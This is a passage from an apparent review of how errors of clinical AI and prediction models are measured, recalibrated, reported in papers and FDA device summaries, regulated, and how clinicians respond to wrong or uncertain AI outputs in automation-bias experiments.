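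The predictions were also too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.304. The slope measures how much the log-odds of the outcome rise when the predicted log-odds rise by 1, so it should equal 1. Correcting for the slope alone, and not for the average risk, changes a prediction of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, to odds of 9^0.304, or about 2 to 1. The slope is uncertain because there were only 18 cases.

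The standard remedy is logistic recalibration, which is Platt scaling with a slope and an intercept fitted to the hospital's own patients. Recalibration doesn't change the order in which a model ranks patients by risk, so version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model would still have had an AUROC of 0.54 at its worst hospital. Retraining can change the order, but none of the studies of version 2 compared the model with and without local retraining on the same patients.

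Some hospitals correct only the intercept, so that the average predicted risk matches the local event rate. Suppose 10% of the patients used to build a model had the disease, and 5% have it at a new hospital. The correction multiplies everyone's odds by (5/95)/(10/90), or 0.47, so a risk of 20% becomes 10.6%. This is right under label shift. Under covariate shift, for instance if the new patients differ only in being younger and the model already accounts for age, the original predictions were correct and the correction would make them too low. Comparing predicted risks with observed risks, instead of comparing only prevalences, would distinguish the two cases.

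Calibration matters most near the risk at which treatment changes. American guidelines from 2013 recommended statins above a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 7.5%. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues proved in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* (2021) that, among all recalibrations that keep patients in the same order of risk, a model gives the greatest net benefit exactly when it is calibrated at the treatment threshold. They propose giving patients near the threshold more weight when fitting the slope and intercept, but the other patients then contribute less information, so the fitted values are less precise.

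The method assumes that the outcomes show what would have happened without treatment. If doctors have given statins to everyone with a high predicted risk, fewer of those patients have heart attacks, and the model appears to overestimate their risk. Recalibrating it on these patients would lower the predictions, and doctors might then withhold the statins that had been preventing heart attacks.

### The objection to recalibrating by reflex

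Swaminathan and colleagues argue that a hospital should find out why a model is miscalibrated before adjusting it. They imagine a model that predicts the return of cancer after surgery, built at hospital A and miscalibrated at hospital B because pathologists there grade tumours differently. Researchers at B recalibrate the model and publish the new version. If B's grading is unusual, most other hospitals should keep the original. If both ways of grading are common, each hospital should choose the version that matches its own. If B is about to adopt A's grading, B should also keep the original, although the recalibrated version fits B's past patients better.

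They also criticise the idea of adjusting models to "local" needs, because nobody has defined how large a local area is. Patients in London may resemble those in Paris more than those in the north-east of England. Knowing why a model is miscalibrated is more useful to other hospitals than a corrected intercept. For example, once researchers know that taking 12 tissue samples finds more prostate cancer than taking six, any hospital can check how many its own doctors take, without collecting new data.

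This is a good argument against automatic recalibration, but hospitals still need to test models locally. Wong, Currey and colleagues could suggest reasons for the differences between their four health systems, such as how many patients had developed sepsis before arriving, but their results would not have let a fifth system work out its own threshold from those reasons. Swaminathan and colleagues accept that finding causes takes expertise and data that a hospital may lack, and they do not oppose recalibration once someone has looked for the cause. Mishra and colleagues argue for the other side but take a similar position. They think it is best to correct the cause, but that recalibration may be sensible when nobody can.

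### Why no validation is final

Wong, Currey and colleagues cite a 2023 paper titled *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. The evidence on sepsis supports this view. An AUROC applies only to a particular version of a model, group of patients, definition of the disease and way of counting predictions, and changing any one of these has changed the result by 0.05 or more. A successful test at four hospitals makes success at a fifth more likely, but it doesn't establish the false alarm rate there. Even at the same hospital, test results describe only the patients and practices of the period tested.

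Swaminathan and colleagues consider it infeasible to run a separate sepsis study at each of the roughly 5,000 American hospitals with an intensive care unit, many of which have fewer than five beds. Many of these studies would also have too few cases to be informative. A hospital with 2,000 stays a year and the same sepsis rate as Tufts would see about 66 cases a year. If the model detected 60% of them, the confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 48% to 72%. Collecting the suggested minimum of 200 cases for a precise calibration curve would take three years, and by then the hospital's laboratory, patients or model might have changed.

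Small hospitals could pool their results with those of similar hospitals. The four health systems did this without sharing patient records. Each ran the same analysis on its own data, and the researchers combined only the results. A small hospital could also run the model for a few months without showing staff the alerts, and count them. This needs no diagnoses, and staff would at least know, before using the model, how many alerts to expect.

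## Audits of how error is reported

A hospital that sees too few cases to test a model has to rely on the error rates that researchers and manufacturers publish. To judge how precise those rates are, it needs the number of test patients or the confidence interval. Several research groups have counted how often scientific papers and the public files on medical devices give this information.

### Missing intervals in imaging papers

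Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence intervals uncovered*, read all 221 segmentation papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing. More than half (54.8%) gave no measure of how much performance varied. About a fifth gave a standard deviation, and most of these did not explain how they calculated it. Only one paper gave a confidence interval, although 83% claimed to outperform the best existing methods.

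The researchers then reconstructed the missing intervals. Most of the papers measure performance with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the reference outline, divided by the sum of the two areas. It is 0 if the outlines do not overlap and 1 if they match perfectly. An interval for the average Dice coefficient requires its standard deviation across images, but that can be estimated from the average itself, since an average near 1 leaves little room for images to differ. Christodoulou and colleagues fitted this relationship to the results of 19 models in an earlier competition with ten segmentation tasks:

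ln(SD) = 2.0310 + 0.0726m − 0.0008m²

Here m is the average Dice coefficient in per cent. For an average of 90%, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. With 62 test images, the 95% interval then runs from about 88% to 92%.

They checked the method on 56 other competitions with known standard deviations. The median difference between the reconstructed and actual interval widths was only 0.0024. But the paper gives the middle half of the differences as 0.0097 to 0.0422, which must be a misprint because that range has to contain the median. So it is unclear how far off a single reconstruction might be.

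Only 77 papers gave enough information for a reconstruction. The reconstructed intervals had a median width of 0.03, three times the median gap of 0.01 between the best and second-best methods. In 65% of these papers, the second-best method's average fell inside the interval around the best method's average.

### Claims that a new method is better

An overlap of this kind does not mean that the ranking is due to chance. The papers usually test both methods on the same images. If both do badly on the same difficult images, the gap between them is more certain than either average. For two methods with the same standard deviation and a correlation of ρ between their scores, the standard error of the gap is

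SD × √( 2(1 − ρ) / n )

With a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, 62 images and a gap of 1 point, the result depends heavily on ρ:

| Correlation (ρ) | Standard error of the gap (points) | Chance that the leading method is not really better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1% |

The last column assumes no prior knowledge of which method is better.

Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, estimated this chance for the same conference and added 126 papers on classification. Papers rarely state how closely two methods agree, so the researchers used typical values from other datasets on which many models had been run.

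| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with a statistical test | 13% | 10% |
| Median test set (images) | 500 | 62 |
| Papers with a chance of a false claim above 5% | 86% | 53% |
| Papers with a chance of a false claim above 30% | 58% | 25% |
| Images needed to support a gap of 0.01 | at least 4,000 | about 620 |

Classification papers do worse despite their larger test sets because the model's answer for each image is only right or wrong. On 500 images, an accuracy gap of 0.01 is five images. If two models disagree on 45 of the 500, and the new one is right on 25 and the old one on 20, there is still a 23% chance that the new one is no better.

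The 86% is not the share of claims that are false, since a claim with a 30% chance of being false is still more likely true than false. The estimates depend on the borrowed agreement values, but the conclusions held when the researchers tried higher and lower ones. Claims would be more likely to be false than estimated if the test set had also been used to choose between models.

### Prediction models in clinical use

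Reporting is often incomplete even for models that have reached patients. Developers had assessed calibration for about a third of the 56 implemented models in the review by Saelmans and colleagues, and had externally validated 27%. The review's table lists an AUROC with a confidence interval for 25 models, an AUROC without one for 27, and no AUROC for four. Only nine models had both an interval and a calibration assessment.

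Saelmans and colleagues also used PROBAST, a tool for judging whether a study's methods are likely to distort its results, and rated the risk of bias as high in 86% of the publications. Their search ended in January 2024, so readers can learn little from the audit about the effect of TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting guideline under which authors should give performance estimates with confidence intervals.

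Other reviews score papers against such guidelines. *Machine learning applications in predicting pharmacological treatment outcomes and responses* examined 30 papers on oesophageal cancer, and the median paper met 65% of the TRIPOD+AI items. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* (2026) cites an average of 63% for CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging. Items count about equally towards these totals, so a paper could score 90% without giving an interval. Scores for individual items are more useful. For example, only 17% of the oesophageal cancer papers dealt with unequal class sizes, which caused the worst failures of confidence intervals in the simulations by André and colleagues.

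### Public summaries of medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices and publishes a summary of the evidence for each. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the three main routes to the market. The first is for high-risk devices and requires evidence of safety and effectiveness. The second is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk. The third, called 510(k), requires the manufacturer to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. About 97% of AI devices take this third route, which does not always require a new clinical study.

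Two audits in 2025 counted what the summaries contain. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, covered 691 devices authorised up to July 2023. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, covered 903 devices up to August 2024. The table gives shares of all devices in each audit:

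| Information in the summary | Lin and colleagues | Windecker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance study | not counted | 56% |
| Sample size | 47% | not given |
| Sensitivity | 24% | 20% |
| Specificity | 22% | 19% |
| AUROC | 6% | 9% |
| Positive predictive value | 6% | not counted |

Windecker and colleagues found that sensitivity was reported for 36% of the 505 devices with a clinical study. That percentage excludes 218 devices whose summaries stated that no such study had taken place and 180 whose summaries did not mention whether there was one. Some of the low reporting rates are unsurprising, because software that only removes noise from a scan has no sensitivity to report.

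Among the studies for which Lin and colleagues found a sample size, the median was 300 patients. At that size, a reported sensitivity of 90% has a 95% interval of about 84% to 94% if half the patients were ill, but about 74% to 97% if only a tenth were.

In a larger audit, *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) screened 1,105 more recent summaries, from 2021 to 2025, for evidence on the six principles of FUTURE-AI, an international guideline for trustworthy AI in healthcare. They excluded 586 that contained no relevant evidence and analysed the other 519. Of these, 58% had evidence of robustness, and 25% turned out to have no evidence for any principle. Of all 1,105 summaries, 27% had evidence of robustness and 65% had no evidence for any principle.

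Salih and colleagues counted uncertainty estimation as evidence of robustness, along with stress tests, ways of handling missing data and tests on different scanners, so the 27% does not show how many devices estimate their own uncertainty. Most of the evidence they found was about whether repeated measurements agreed. Their search terms included "repeatability" and "bias" but not "uncertainty", "calibration" or "confidence interval", although they also read some summaries that contained none of the terms. Neither they nor the two earlier audits counted how many summaries include confidence intervals.

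Evidence from registered trials is even rarer. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* linked only 34 of the devices authorised up to December 2025 to a registered prospective trial.

### Errors measured but not published

A figure missing from a public summary may still be in the manufacturer's confidential submission. *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices* argues that critics often mistake limited transparency for limited testing. Carey's *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards* describes the case made by Abdul Rahman Diab and William Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, who have helped develop authorised devices. In their experience, the FDA expects test data from several clinical sites not used in training. They suspect that nearly all AI devices that take measurements from images were tested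 on real patients, even where the summary mentions no such test.

Their experience suggests that a blank in an audit does not prove that nobody measured the error. But it is anecdotal, and outsiders cannot check it without access to the submissions. Lin and colleagues also found peer-reviewed research on 39% of the devices, so some results are published elsewhere. A hospital choosing between two products cannot use an unpublished interval. Diab and Lotter therefore propose a mandatory checklist for the summaries and an independent database of test results.

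Europe publishes less about AI devices and, as Windecker and colleagues note, has no dedicated public list of them. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the public documentation of products sold in Europe for transparency. Products with peer-reviewed publications received 23% to 61% of the possible score, and those without received 6% to 12%.

*SMART*, a proposed template for documenting clinical AI, has separate fields for the performance a developer claims and the performance an evaluation has confirmed. In its example, the developer claims an AUROC of 0.78 and an expected calibration error of 0.03, while the fields for confirmed results are marked "pending". This would at least let an auditor distinguish unconfirmed figures from missing ones.

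### Reporting only the likeliest diagnosis

A device can also leave out the uncertainty of a single output, by giving only the likeliest diagnosis. Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, show how this can mislead even when the model's probabilities are correct. In their invented example, a patient has chest discomfort, and "risk" means the chance of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days:

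| Cause | Probability | Risk if this is the cause | Contribution to the patient's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux | 52% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Muscle or bone pain | 18% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 18% | 15% | 2.70% |
| Pulmonary embolism | 8% | 10% | 0.80% |
| Aortic dissection | 4% | 50% | 2.00% |
| Total | 100% | | 5.57% |

Each contribution is the product of the values in the two columns before it. If a device reports only "reflux", a reader would infer a risk of 0.1%, less than a fiftieth of the true figure. If an insurer pays for a scan when the risk is at least 2%, this patient qualifies based on the full list but not on reflux alone.

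A partial list can be just as misleading. If the software reports only the first two causes and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%, the risk again comes out as 0.1%. If it instead reports that 30% of the probability belongs to unlisted causes, with risks between 10% and 50%, the patient's risk must be between 3.1% and 15.1%, which is enough to approve the scan.

The calculation also assumes that the risk for each cause applies to the patient being assessed. A pulmonary embolism may be far more dangerous for a frail person of 85 than for an otherwise healthy person of 40. Humpherys and Jones acknowledge that such differences can make the full calculation worse than a well-chosen label. They want developers to report how often the two methods lead to different decisions. Developers can measure this without following up patients, but they need outcomes to find out which decisions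 were right.

### Checks by hospitals

Hospitals can make up for poor reporting by testing models themselves. In January 2025, Paige Nong and colleagues published an analysis in *Health Affairs* of a 2023 national survey of American hospitals. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had evaluated the models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had evaluated them for bias.

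The figures come from the hospitals' own answers, and a hospital that tested a model on 100 patients could count the same as one that tested it on 100,000. The figures therefore show roughly how common local testing is, but not how many hospitals know a model's error with useful precision.

### Advice and binding rules

Most documents that ask for a statement of error are advice. The table shows their status in late 2026:

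| Document | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | confidence intervals for performance in papers | voluntary |
| PROBAST+AI (2025), an update of PROBAST | a judgement of whether a study measured performance properly | voluntary |
| FUTURE-AI (2025) | calibrated estimates of uncertainty | voluntary |
| FDA draft guidance on AI devices (2025) | confidence intervals for all performance estimates | draft, non-binding |
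| EU Medical Device Regulation (2017) | an independent check that the clinical evidence is adequate | binding |
| EU AI Act (2024), Articles 14 and 15 | human oversight, and accuracy figures in the instructions for use | binding, but not yet in application for medical devices |

Advice alone has had limited effect. More than half of the 2023 segmentation papers reported no measure of variation, such as error bars, even though MICCAI already asked authors for one in its checklist.

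FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) has the clearest wording: "All performance estimates should be provided with confidence intervals." This sentence is about labelling, the information that comes with a device, so hospitals would get the intervals directly if it were followed. The draft also recommends describing the uncertainty in the reference diagnoses and suggests testing at three or more American sites in different regions. It only recommends confidence intervals, although André and colleagues write that FDA requires them in submissions. Federal regulations do set binding conditions for particular types of device. Christodoulou and colleagues cite two of these regulations, both on radiology software, among the texts that stress variability and confidence intervals.

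The draft dates from January 2025 and was not yet final in October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is one of the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began that month. It was on the second-tier list in an earlier set of priorities. Like the draft, the final version will not bind manufacturers.

FDA loosened some of its other guidance in January 2026, according to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026). The agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. It also widened the range of software that can advise clinicians without FDA treating it as a device. In deciding which software falls in that range, it no longer considers automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion against other evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation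 of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) points out that FDA regulates only some of the AI used in healthcare. Software that FDA doesn't regulate has no public summary to audit.

The rules for devices based on generative AI, such as language models, are at an even earlier stage. The FDA published a discussion paper in August 2026 that proposes assessing these devices partly the way medical schools assess trainee doctors. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the discussion paper sets no expectations about evidence. The agency plans to draft guidance in fiscal year 2027.

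The EU AI Act imposes stronger legal requirements but is less specific about error. Article 15 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its accuracy and how the developer measured it. Article 14 requires a design that lets people disregard an output and helps them stay aware of automation bias. Neither article mentions confidence intervals or requires an uncertainty for each output, so a manufacturer could apparently meet Article 15's duty to state accuracy with a single percentage. Under the Act as adopted, these requirements apply from August 2027 to AI in medical devices that need independent assessment, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the date to August 2028.

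## Experiments with clinicians who receive wrong or uncertain outputs

Article 14 of the EU AI Act relies on a person who can disregard a wrong output, but that person has to notice the error first. Researchers have tested how often clinicians notice such errors by deliberately giving them wrong outputs.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms and brain scans

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. They assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, which expresses how strongly the image suggests cancer. The suggested category was correct for the first ten mammograms, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

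| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

At these rates, an inexperienced radiologist would rate about 62% of the 40 mammograms correctly, compared with 70% by copying every suggestion. Even a very experienced radiologist would rate only about 71% correctly.

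The table compares different mammograms, so it does not show how the radiologists would have rated the same 12 images without a suggestion. If those 12 were harder to read, part of the drop would have occurred anyway.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids this problem, because nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. For very experienced readers, it was 19 both times. Each level had only three readers, so other very experienced readers might still be swayed by the AI's errors, as very experienced radiologists were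 in the mammography experiment.

### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, with little difference between the groups, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

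Three reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the answers. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores cover all six cases, but the flawed set contained errors in only three. If the three error-free recommendations helped both groups equally, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points in each case that contained one.

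Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether wrong advice was worse than no advice. Jabbour's team did measure a baseline without AI. McKnight's Senior Living reports that clinicians working alone diagnosed three conditions with 73.0% accuracy. Accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points with predictions from a standard model and fell by 11.3 points with predictions from a systematically biased one. At these rates, a hospital's overall accuracy would fall below the baseline if more than about a fifth of its predictions came from the biased model.

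*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result from a simulation with 223 health professionals. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy below the baseline, while correct advice reportedly increased the probability of an accurate decision tenfold. The tenfold figure must refer to the odds, unless baseline accuracy was 10% or less.

### Agreement without influence

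*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with residents in breast imaging, counts every answer that matches a model's wrong suggestion as automation bias. This overstates the model's influence if some residents would have made the same mistake without it.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports an experiment in which thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. A diagnostic assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in about half of them. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations with the suggestion on screen and in 38.8% without it. More than two thirds of the matches with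 the suggestion on screen would therefore probably have occurred anyway. The difference of 17 points could be due to chance (P = 0.09).

The same assistant also improved the doctors' diagnoses. They could submit up to three per consultation, and the share of consultations with at least one correct diagnosis rose from 62.3% to 74.6%. But the doctors were not allowed to look anything up, which probably made the assistant more useful than it would be in real practice. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

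Researchers can also measure a model's influence by recording a doctor's opinion before showing the model's output. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, where 28 physicians each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases. After giving an initial diagnosis, the physicians saw ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1 and then its reasoning. The less experienced physicians became more accurate, while specialists did not benefit significantly. When the model missed the correct diagnosis, physicians often did no better than before, and some did worse.

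People may not be able to tell whether a model has helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 65 of 185 medical students became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy did not change. Asking users how much a model influenced them would therefore not distinguish those it helped from those it misled.

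### Errors in discharge summaries

Doctors may be better at catching some kinds of error than others. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial at a paediatric emergency department that randomly assigned 153 children to a discharge document assembled from standard templates or one drafted by a language model. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of whom had an AI draft. The errors in the AI drafts came from the model itself, and the documents were for real patients.

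Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing them. They removed 18 of 22 statements that the child's record did not support (82%, 95% interval about 60% to 95%), but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly (27%, 95% interval 11% to 50%).

A likely reason is that an invented symptom conflicts with what the doctor remembers about the child, while a wrong expansion of an abbreviation can look normal. "MS", for instance, can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate. To catch the mistake, the doctor has to compare the draft with the original note, which uses up some of the time the draft was supposed to save.

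Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential. By the 3/n rule, zero in 58 AI-assisted records is still compatible with a serious error in about one record in 20. Yesil also warns against measuring safety by the number of edits, because a doctor can rewrite half a summary and still leave a dangerous mistake in it.

### Explanations

An explanation might help doctors notice a plausible-looking error by exposing faulty reasoning, or it could make the wrong answer more convincing. In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians were 61.7% accurate when the biased model gave no explanation and 63.9% accurate when it did, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The difference was not statistically significant, and both figures were well below the 73.0% that clinicians achieved alone.

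In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Each radiologist received the same 20 cases with scans. The outputs were a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

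| Output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone (percentage points, 95% interval) | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was also wrong.

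The results of Spitzer and colleagues only weakly support their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct a model's errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed 30.4% of the diagnoses that came with reasoning and 30.6% of those without. GPT-4 also diagnosed one more case in 20 correctly when it wrote out its reasoning, so the radiologists who saw the reasoning received better advice.

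Two further analyses, meant to remove this advantage, gave different results. One adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, and the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with a diagnosis alone. The other used only the cases in which all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, and found no significant benefit from the reasoning. That analysis had fewer cases, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

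The results with ranked lists suggest that showing several diagnoses may not make readers more careful. The correct diagnosis was on the list in 80% of cases, yet radiologists usually adopted the first entry even when it was wrong. Unlike conformal prediction sets, these lists always had five entries, so their length could not show that one patient was harder to diagnose than another.

### Displays of uncertainty

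Dratsch's team suggested showing radiologists the probability of each output, according to The ASCO Post's *AI-Based Decision Support Systems for Mammography*. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a related idea with language models. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light.

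The group with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the Pakistani trial, the same number of planted errors had lowered scores by 14 points, so the cues may have offset about half of that drop. This comparison is rough because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different physicians.

The trial tested both cues together, so it cannot show whether the traffic light would have worked without the benchmark figure. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families, which makes it closer to a second opinion than to an expression of ChatGPT's own uncertainty. Other models may easily detect an error that a researcher has inserted into a good answer but be worse at detecting ChatGPT's natural mistakes, which they may share.

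Showing readers an AI result can also change how sure they are without making them look at the image again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) studied radiology residents who reassessed mammograms after seeing the AI's level of suspicion. Residents gave mixed reasons for changing a category, including that the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

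### When a display can improve a decision

A probability can help a doctor choose between two diagnoses if it is calibrated and the doctor knows something that the model does not. Suppose a model has seen only a chest X-ray and has to choose between pneumonia and heart failure. The doctor also knows that the patient stopped taking diuretics last week, and that this is four times as common among patients with heart failure as among those with pneumonia. By Bayes' rule,

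odds of pneumonia = p / (1 − p) × 1/4

where p is the model's probability of pneumonia.

| Model's probability of pneumonia | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after | Likelier diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.375 | 27% | heart failure |
| 95% | 19 | 4.75 | 83% | pneumonia |

The doctor should overrule the model at 60% and accept its diagnosis at 95%. Without the percentage, the doctor would see only "pneumonia" both times. If an overconfident model displayed 95% when the correct figure was 60%, the doctor would accept a diagnosis that was probably wrong.

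A doctor who has seen only the same X-ray as the model, and cannot read it better, cannot improve on the model's answer, so pneumonia is the better answer whether the displayed probability is 60% or 95%. The display can still be useful, because 60% may prompt the doctor to examine the patient again or order a test, which can provide information the model lacks.

The calculation also assumes that the doctor's evidence is separate from the model's. If the doctor suspects heart failure because the heart looks enlarged on the X-ray, the model may already have taken that into account, and multiplying the odds would count it twice. This is hard to avoid because a doctor rarely knows which features of an image determined the model's probability.

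### Rejection of correct advice

Doctors also reject correct advice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by several radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion, the opposite of automation bias. In the mammography experiment, for example, radiologists at every level of experience chose a different category for 18% to 20% of the mammograms when the suggested category was correct.

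The best-known evidence comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, either with conventional resources alone or with a language model as well. The median score was 74% without the model and 76% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the model, GPT-4, scored 92% on its own.

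Physicians with GPT-4 therefore scored far below what the model could achieve. This is only indirect evidence that they rejected its answers, because some may not have seen its best answer. They may have asked it narrow questions or not used it for every case.

Editing can remove good material too. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues had six emergency physicians in South Korea write discharge notes for 50 patients by hand and with AI drafts. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, reports that the AI drafts scored 4.34 out of 5 for completeness and the physicians' edited versions 4.23. Notes written by hand scored 4.03. Some of the physicians' cuts to the drafts may have been sensible.

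### Net errors

Whether wrong advice accepted or correct advice rejected does more damage depends on how often the doctor and the model disagree, and on which of them is right. Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 730 of 1,000 patients correctly, as in Jabbour's baseline, and a model is right for 850 of the same patients. The remaining numbers are invented:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
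| Doctor right | 650 | 80 |
| Doctor wrong | 200 | 70 |

Let b be the share of the 200 correct suggestions that the doctor accepts after first thinking otherwise, and a the share of the 80 wrong suggestions that change a correct opinion. Then

errors = 270 − 200b + 80a

At another hospital, the same model is right for only 600 patients, because the scanners are different. The doctor is as accurate as before, but now the model alone is right for 130 patients and the doctor alone is right for 260.

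| How the doctor handles disagreement | b | a | Errors, model 85% accurate | Errors, model 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the model | 0% | 0% | 270 | 270 |
| Follows it 40% of the time | 40% | 40% | 222 | 322 |
| Always follows it | 100% | 100% | 150 | 400 |
| Partly tells good advice from bad | 70% | 20% | 146 | 231 |

At the first hospital, the doctor who follows the model 40% of the time accepts 32 wrong suggestions and rejects 120 correct ones. A course that made this doctor more sceptical of all advice would increase errors. At the second hospital, following the model 40% of the time introduces 104 errors and corrects 52, so more scepticism would reduce them.

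When a and b are equal, the change in errors depends only on how often the doctor follows the model and on whether the doctor or the model is more accurate. A doctor cannot know whether to trust the model more or less without knowing its error at that hospital. Only the doctor in the last row makes fewer errors at both hospitals than a doctor working alone. An uncertainty display can have that effect only if it raises b or lowers a without changing the other by the same amount in the same direction. A warning that makes doctors distrust every output lowers both a and b.

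These totals do not measure how serious each error is, so the first hospital could be worse off if the 32 accepted errors did more harm than the 80 corrected ones would have done.

### Differences between simulations and practice

Most of these experiments include many more serious errors than a doctor would normally see. The suggestions were wrong for 30% of the mammograms after the training set, and the two ChatGPT trials put errors into half of the recommendations. By comparison, TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports on a ten-week pilot at Stanford in which physicians assessed 100 AI-written summaries. They found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and invented content in 2%. They rated one summary as likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators later judged that it posed no risk. Minor errors were therefore common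 and serious ones rare, although these figures include only the errors that physicians noticed.

Experiments with a high rate of planted errors exaggerate how many mistakes reach patients. If doctors miss 80% of a model's errors, a model that is wrong for 300 of 1,000 patients causes 240 wrong diagnoses, while one that is wrong for ten causes eight. But doctors could miss a larger share of errors in practice, because a doctor who has seen a model be right 99 times in a row has less reason to check the hundredth output than a participant who keeps seeing mistakes.

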